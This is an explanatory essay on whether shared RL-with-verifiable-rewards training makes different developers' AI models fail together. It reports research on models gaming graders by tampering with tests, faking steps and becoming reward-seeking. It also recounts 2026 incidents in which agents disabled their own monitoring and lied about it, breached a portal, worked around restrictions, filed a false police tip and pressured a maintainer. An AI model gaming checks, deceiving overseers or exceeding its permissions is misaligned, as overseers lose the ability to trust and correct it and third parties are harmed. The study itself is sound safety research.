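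The benchmark reports how often each model exploits a task but not which tasks, so it can't show whether the failures are statistically correlated across models. If o3 and R1-Zero exploited tasks independently, both would exploit the same task about 1.6% of the time. If R1-Zero exploited every task that o3 did, the overlap would be 11.8%. The published rates are consistent with either case. The types of exploit hint at some similarity between the two models. Both mostly faked required steps or tampered with the measurement, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro more often copied leaked answers or wrote code only to pass the visible checks.

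*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) also compared models across companies, and found both a shared failure and a sharp difference. Four models from OpenAI and Alibaba played small grid puzzles with a visible score and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, the visible score rewards stepping on arrow tiles and the hidden score rewards progress round the track. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, stepped back and forth on one tile and earned a hidden score of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, also a reasoning model, completed laps and earned 48.4.

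In another puzzle, all four models took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. Two of the four answer without a long chain of thought, so this failure doesn't require reasoning training. The shortcut may not be reward hacking, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell the models the goal or that the area was off limits. Good scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on a test of accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

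### Cheating that RL amplifies

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that can show when a model learned to exploit its grader, which comparisons of finished models can't. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. The training reward combines the test result with a basic reward for format. A separate score, hidden from the model, checks the arithmetic. The researchers could count cheats exactly, because any answer that passes the test but fails the arithmetic check is a cheat.

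Eight small open models were first trained with RL alone. Two of them, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then added an imitation stage. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the ones that passed the test, which is a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 190 of these cheats, or 1.2%, passed the test and stayed in the training set. After imitation alone, the models still almost never cheated. RL then raised the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B above 96% in the final evaluation, while the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero with the same data and reward.

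Llama models can learn to cheat too. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% were cheats, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time. A Qwen model of similar size cheated about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were cheats, and about half the time when the share was higher. Susceptibility depends on the particular model and on how much cheating it has seen, and knowing which company made the model is a poor guide to either.

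Two models from the same family, with the same grader, also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always disabled the test, an exploit it had learned from o4-mini. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned through RL alone, found its own exploit. It never touched the test and instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

Distillation is a more direct route to shared failures than a common algorithm. A few examples of cheating from an OpenAI model were enough to make an Alibaba model start cheating, and a filter based on test results did not remove them. Developers who train on a rival's outputs could import its exploits in the same way, although Khalifa and colleagues showed this only for small models.

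Imitation can transmit other unwanted behavior in much larger models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with SFT but not RL. It was prone to blackmail in a contrived test scenario and to confusion about the date, and they traced both mainly to the teacher model whose answers it had imitated. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts did not. RL is therefore only one possible cause when several developers' models share a bad habit.

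Still, other experiments show that RL can strengthen exploits and that models carry them into new settings. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR stopped looking for general rules in logic puzzles and listed the answer for each example, which the verifier accepted. This resembles the `fib(n)` function that stores the three values its tests check. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on the numbers game carried over to ordinary programming problems. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning made OpenAI's open gpt-oss models exploit kinds of flaws the training hadn't covered, whether or not anyone asked them to.

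### A test for reward-seeking

Reward hacking may be just a fixed habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether RL also produces a broader tendency, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Ordinary tests may not reveal this tendency, because the model can behave well as long as it believes the grader wants good behavior.

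The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed what the model believed and watched whether its behavior followed:

1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
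3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses the style more often, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The test includes users because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. The researchers put the beliefs in training documents because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

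They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the versions increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on, while their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed little. RL had therefore made them more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

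The most striking result comes from an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | About 0.75 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | About 4.2 |

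The researchers use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p, for their coding results because a gap in percentage points shrinks as rates approach 0 or 100%. By either measure, the late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. It was breaking its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

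These figures describe unfinished versions of one company's model, and safety training may have changed the behavior before release. Safety training evidently doesn't always remove it, since gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released, also favored the grader by 33 points on one coding style. A copy of that model that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report that Redwood's similar copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shifted far less, and they attribute the difference to how thoroughly each model had absorbed the hacking.

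The evidence from Anthropic is weaker. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. In Claude Fable 5, internal signals that distinguished easily exploited tasks from others grew stronger over training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. Nobody outside OpenAI and Apollo has reported the full test on another leading developer's training run, so it's unclear whether other developers' models would show the same trend.

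*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the finding on versions of the open model OLMo 3 from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and it may have missed a real effect, because documents of this kind don't always influence a model's later behavior. Højmark and colleagues had trouble getting their own models to recall the planted beliefs on some tasks. If the null result holds, though, RLVR alone isn't enough to produce reward-seeking.

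OLMo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, and its RL covered a much narrower range of tasks than a frontier developer would use. That difference could matter because *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly every task, while a habit suited to one task is useless on the next. If that is right, the tendency would appear mainly at companies that train on many environments, as most frontier developers do. This is still a hypothesis, and OLMo models are not generally resistant to bad rewards. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to reward-hack and then also misbehaved on other tests.

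### Why RL makes some traits more common

A verifier can change behavior that it never checks. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For behavior that is visible in a model's answers, it reduces to

change in trait level = covariance of ω and s

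where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and one step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.04, so agreement rises to 24%. The reward doesn't have to mention hints. It is enough that answers which agree with them are correct more often than the rest.

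Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, and the equation closely predicted the change.

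Every run used the same verifier, algorithm and model, and only the reliability of the hints differed. Two developers could run identical RLVR code and get models with different side effects, because different features of their training problems correlate with correct answers. Training on the same problems would make the side effects more alike, so buying training data from the same suppliers matters more than using the same algorithm.

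Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a related method for studying larger models, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The aim is to quantify what made a misaligned trait spread, rather than argue about it, so that a developer can change the responsible part of training. If several companies applied the method to their own runs, they could learn whether the same pressure caused a failure they shared.

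### The incidents of 2026

Failures also occurred on real systems in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI later described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied weakening it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

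Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a July case that Fortune also covered, a smaller Claude model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders.

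The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. During a test in July, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. It found no resulting harm.

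Three organizations made these disclosures, but the models came from only two developers. Other companies may have had fewer incidents, looked less carefully, or published less. The list is therefore no basis for comparing developers or concluding that the problem is universal.

In many of the cases, an agent met an obstacle while trying to finish a task and got past it when it should have stopped. Anthropic says this of most of its cases, and OpenAI's monitoring cases look similar. The police tip fits less well, because a false report isn't obviously a way around an obstacle. The UK test went well beyond over-eagerness, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

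RLVR could plausibly encourage this pattern. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that a restriction blocks. In seven it stops and reports the problem, and in one it bypasses the restriction and finishes the task. If the verifier checks only whether the task is done, GRPO gives the bypass an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. Enough tasks like that would teach a model to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around. A developer can prevent this by rewarding a correct report or penalizing the workaround, but only if someone anticipates the case and writes it into the grader.

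The incidents do not establish that this happened. OpenAI said that its monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, but also that it had no satisfying explanation. Outsiders can't test the cause, because the closed developers don't release versions of a model from before and after RLVR. Greater opportunity could instead explain the timing. Few chat models of 2023 could have breached a data portal, however they were trained, because companies hadn't given them the tools or access.

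### A common weakness at different rates

Shared exposure to reward hacking isn't new either. Under RLHF, models learned to exploit reward models, and Çağatan and Zhao count the flattery of some OpenAI chat models as an example. RLVR replaced reward models with automatic checks, which models could also trick. In that respect it repeated the earlier convergence, since developers again adopted a method with a known weakness at about the same time, and the weakness then appeared in several developers' models.

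Whether RLVR gave them a correlated failure is a stricter question. The best evidence that comparable models without RLVR have less of the weakness comes from one pair of DeepSeek models, which also differ in other ways. The OLMo replication is evidence against this claim, at least for reward-seeking. How often two models would fail together also depends on how much their exploits overlap. There is almost no evidence on whether they overlap more than task difficulty explains, because published tests report each model's exploit rate but not which tasks it exploited.

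The training method alone can't explain the large differences in exploit rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 3.9% of standard tasks and its successor none, and two models of similar size ended up at 96% and near zero after identical training. The base model, the examples a model has imitated, the protection of the graders and the safety training all seem to matter, and developers choose those separately. The method probably creates an incentive to exploit graders, and these other choices determine how often a model does so.

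When one company's model checks another's, a shared tendency to cheat may also do less damage than shared wrong answers, because a checker that would have cheated on the same task may still recognize cheating. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 often answered, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful. The danger is greater if the checker is reward-seeking, because its verdict might then depend on what it expects its own grader to reward.

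## Probability models: what a common method does to joint failure

When one company's model fails, other companies' models may be able to limit the damage, for example by detecting an attack or taking over the work. They can't do this if they fail at the same time. So it matters whether developers' failures are independent, even if each developer's own risk stays the same.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious failure over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

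Now suppose all five use the same training method, and there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that makes them all fail. To keep each developer's total risk at 10%, its chance of failing for some other reason has to fall to q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10. That makes q about 5.3%, and the two results become:

- at least one fails: 1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)⁵, or 27.5%
- all five fail: 0.05 + 0.95 × q⁵, or 5.0%

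The same calculation works for other chances of a shared flaw.

| Chance of a shared flaw | At least one fails | Three or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.0% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 38.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 9% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The average number of failures is 0.5 in every row, but a shared flaw concentrates them in fewer, larger events. If a single failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, the developers are safer with the common method, because the chance of any failure falls from 41% to 27.5%. If the other developers could contain a single failure, the common method is much worse, because it makes failure by all five about 5,000 times as likely.

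Many cases lie in between, with one failure doing some harm and five doing more. If the chance of a shared flaw is 5%, the common method does less expected harm unless the extra harm from all five failing is more than about 2.7 times the harm from any failure at all.

The chance that all five developers fail is almost exactly the chance of a shared flaw, so halving all their other risks would barely change it. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes failure by all five a thousand times as likely as it would be if their failures were independent, although it hardly changes the chance that at least one fails.

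### The effective number of developers

A standard formula converts correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. For N sources whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ,

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of N independent errors has 1/N of the variance of a single error. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) times as large. The effective number is how many independent errors would give an average with that same variance.

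For ten sources with a correlation of 0.70, the formula gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, also about 1.4 here, however many sources there are. Begin and colleagues saw this limit in their prediction markets when they increased the number of copies of one model from 5 to 40. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market became no more accurate.

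In the five-developer example, a 5% chance of a shared flaw gives a correlation of 0.47, so the five developers count as about 1.7 independent ones.

The effective number is useful for averages and votes, but it doesn't determine the chance that everyone fails. Suppose every developer's risk depends on changing circumstances rather than a single shared flaw, and is almost zero most of the time but occasionally close to certain failure. A beta distribution can model this with each developer's risk still at 10% and the correlation still at 0.47, so the effective number is unchanged. But all five developers then fail together only 2.2% of the time, compared with 5% under the shared flaw.

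### Programs written several times over

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

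The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle.

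Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They doubted that the specification caused the faults, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. They also warned that their result came from one small program and showed only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

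Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate teams might fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence gives only the first term. That term equals the probability of joint failure only if the variance is zero, which means every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers worked separately.

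The difference can be large. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee invented, a program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. Two programs then fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, compared with 0.04 in a million if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 programs instead of five to get its failure rate below one in a billion.

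Voting can increase errors. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a vote among three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises that figure. A vote among AI models would have the same problem with any question that most of them get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe joint failure, since its probability varies from input to input.

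### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those had no failures on the million inputs that followed.

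Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Switching to another coding system didn't help much. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

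Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173. Voting therefore worked well against errors unique to one program but much less well against the mistake the programs shared.

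The experiment can't show whether RLVR caused the overlap, because it didn't compare models before and after RLVR. The students of the 1980s also made mistakes in geometry together, though they shared no such training method. The lower ratio of actual to expected joint failures (3.7, against about 10 for the students) doesn't mean that the agents were more independent, because the one bad program raised the expected number, and within a single programming language the ratio ranged from 17 to 155.

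### What a different method could add

An input that is hard for one training method may be easy for another, so developers' choice of method can affect how often their models fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods. They found that using different methods makes joint failure less likely, and that in theory it can be even rarer than if the programs failed independently.

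Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally common. Models trained by method A fail on 20% of the first kind and never on the second, while models trained by method B do the reverse. Every model fails on 10% of tasks overall. Two models trained separately by method A fail together on 2% of tasks, twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent. A model trained by method A and one trained by method B never fail together.

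So the harm from every developer using RLVR depends on whether models trained with some other method would fail on different tasks. If every practical method produces models that struggle with the same tasks, developers lose little by all choosing the same one. Comparing two models trained with RLVR can't show whether this is the case, however low the correlation between their failures, because it doesn't measure how a model trained differently would do.

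### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes unusually wrong. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm has a ranking of the candidates, and the firms choose in random order, each hiring the person highest on its ranking who is still available.

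Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time. An algorithm does so 60% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. (These figures use the Mallows model, which multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair in the wrong order, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

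| The firm uses | If the other firm uses its own evaluators | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if neither used it. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time when they share a ranking, compared with 11.6% when they use separate rankings, because separate rankings give the second firm a chance to notice a good candidate the first one missed.

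Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. The other is that a firm that chooses second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

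The loss may be small. In this example it is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Developers had a similar incentive to adopt RLVR, because it improved their own models. But the harm in the hiring model comes from firms using the same ranking, and developers who use the same training method still train separate models. If each firm had its own equally accurate algorithm, with independent errors, each would get 6.32, more than when neither used one. A grader that several developers share, or a rival's outputs that they all train on, resembles the shared ranking more than GRPO does.

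Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models might all fail on the same case. Sometimes training goes wrong by chance, and retraining on the same data may produce a model that succeeds. At other times the data contain nothing about the case, so retraining on them doesn't help.

If one case in 1,000 is of a rare type and several developers train on the same 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that the examples include none of that type. All the models may then fail on it, however many there are. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues' theorems cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models, but two developers that bought problems from the same supplier could share such a gap.

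### Is it lucky that companies build AI alike?

Some people concerned with AI safety think it is safer for developers to share a method. If any one developer's failure would be catastrophic, there are more ways for that to happen when developers use different methods. A common method also makes safety research more useful, because researchers have only one kind of system to study and a solution found at one company is likely to work at others. On this view, a smaller developer with unusual methods may add more risk than a leading developer that uses the common one.

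Some evidence suggests that fixes transfer between developers. In Thaman's tests, better-protected graders sharply reduced reward hacking across models from four companies. Developers can also learn from each other's failures. In the five-developer example, if the first company's failure gives the others an 80% chance of fixing the shared flaw in time, the chance that all five fail drops from 5% to 1%.

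That is still a thousand times the figure for independent failures, and it assumes the first failure is visible and comes early enough. A flaw that stays hidden until every company has released its models gives no warning. If models learned to hide bad behaviour until they could get away with it, the first sign could come from several companies' models at once.

The main argument against uniformity is that it leaves developers with no other method to fall back on. If one method turns out to be unsafe, a developer with a well-tested alternative can keep working while the others stop, and its models can be used to check the other developers' models. If nobody has maintained an alternative, the industry has to develop one during a crisis.

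Shared faults are also harder to recognise when researchers compare only similar models, as Jo and colleagues found. If every leading model had been trained with RLVR, researchers could blame a task's difficulty for failures that the training method caused.

Both arguments depend on what the developers share. Developers can publish their failures and share methods for protecting graders without using the same training problems or graders. They would keep much of the benefit of shared lessons while leaving fewer ways for one flaw to affect every developer. A flaw in the idea of rewarding only final answers would still affect them all.

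### Overlapping safety techniques

The same arithmetic applies within a company that relies on several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases.

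Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. They judge that RLHF is vulnerable to five of the conditions:

- capabilities that grow very far or very suddenly
- models that start pretending early in training to share human goals
- narrow training, such as on insecure code, that causes bad behaviour elsewhere
- tasks whose results are about as hard to judge as to produce
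- models that behave well in training but badly in new situations

Two related techniques, replacing human feedback with an AI's and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, are vulnerable to all five as well. Both are also exposed to collusion between models. Using all three techniques together would therefore add less safety than using three that fail independently.

Other techniques overlap less. Representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal signals behind a behaviour, is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Together they would cover almost every condition, except that good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. The least exposed techniques would be expensive or would make models less capable, so companies have little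 incentive to use them.

The researchers call these judgements exploratory, and the judgements are not entirely consistent. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing at the same time, so the table doesn't measure how correlated their failures are.

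RLVR isn't among the seven techniques, and companies use it mainly to make models more capable. It avoids one of RLHF's weaknesses on tasks where a program can judge the result, but a verifier doesn't ensure that a model will behave well in new situations. Since most developers kept RLHF when they added RLVR, a flaw in either could now affect them all. If each method had an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance of failure would be 9.75% if either flaw were enough to cause it, and 0.25% if it took both. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether each kind of training corrects the other's flaws, and nobody has measured that.

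### Measurements and guesses

Most of the numbers that these models need for RLVR are unknown.

| Input | What researchers have measured | What is still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | Ten had released reasoning models by April 2026 | How many of them share training problems or graders |
| Each developer's risk | Rates of reward hacking on test tasks | The chance of a serious failure in real use |
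| Correlation between developers | 0.40 for wrong answers from four small models | The correlation for reward hacking or serious failures |
| RLVR's effect on correlation | A rise of 0.03 between copies of one small model | Its effect between different developers' models |
| Chance of a flaw in the common method | Nothing | All of it, including the 5% used above |
| Containment | How well some monitors catch bad behaviour in tests | Whether other developers could contain a real failure |

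With the measured correlation of 0.40, which is not adjusted for hard questions, the formula would give five developers an effective number of 1.9. That figure would describe small models answering questions about common misconceptions, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for agents that bypass a security restriction.

The risk of joint failure depends most on the chance of a shared flaw, and experience so far provides little evidence about that chance. Developers have used RLVR widely for about two years. If there were a 1% chance each year that a flaw would cause all of them to fail, the chance of two years without such a failure would be 98%. At 5% a year, it would still be 90%.

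Researchers could measure the correlation for smaller failures much sooner by recording which tasks each model exploits before and after RLVR, much as Knight and Leveson recorded which inputs each program failed on. They would still have to guess how far the result applies to rare, serious failures.
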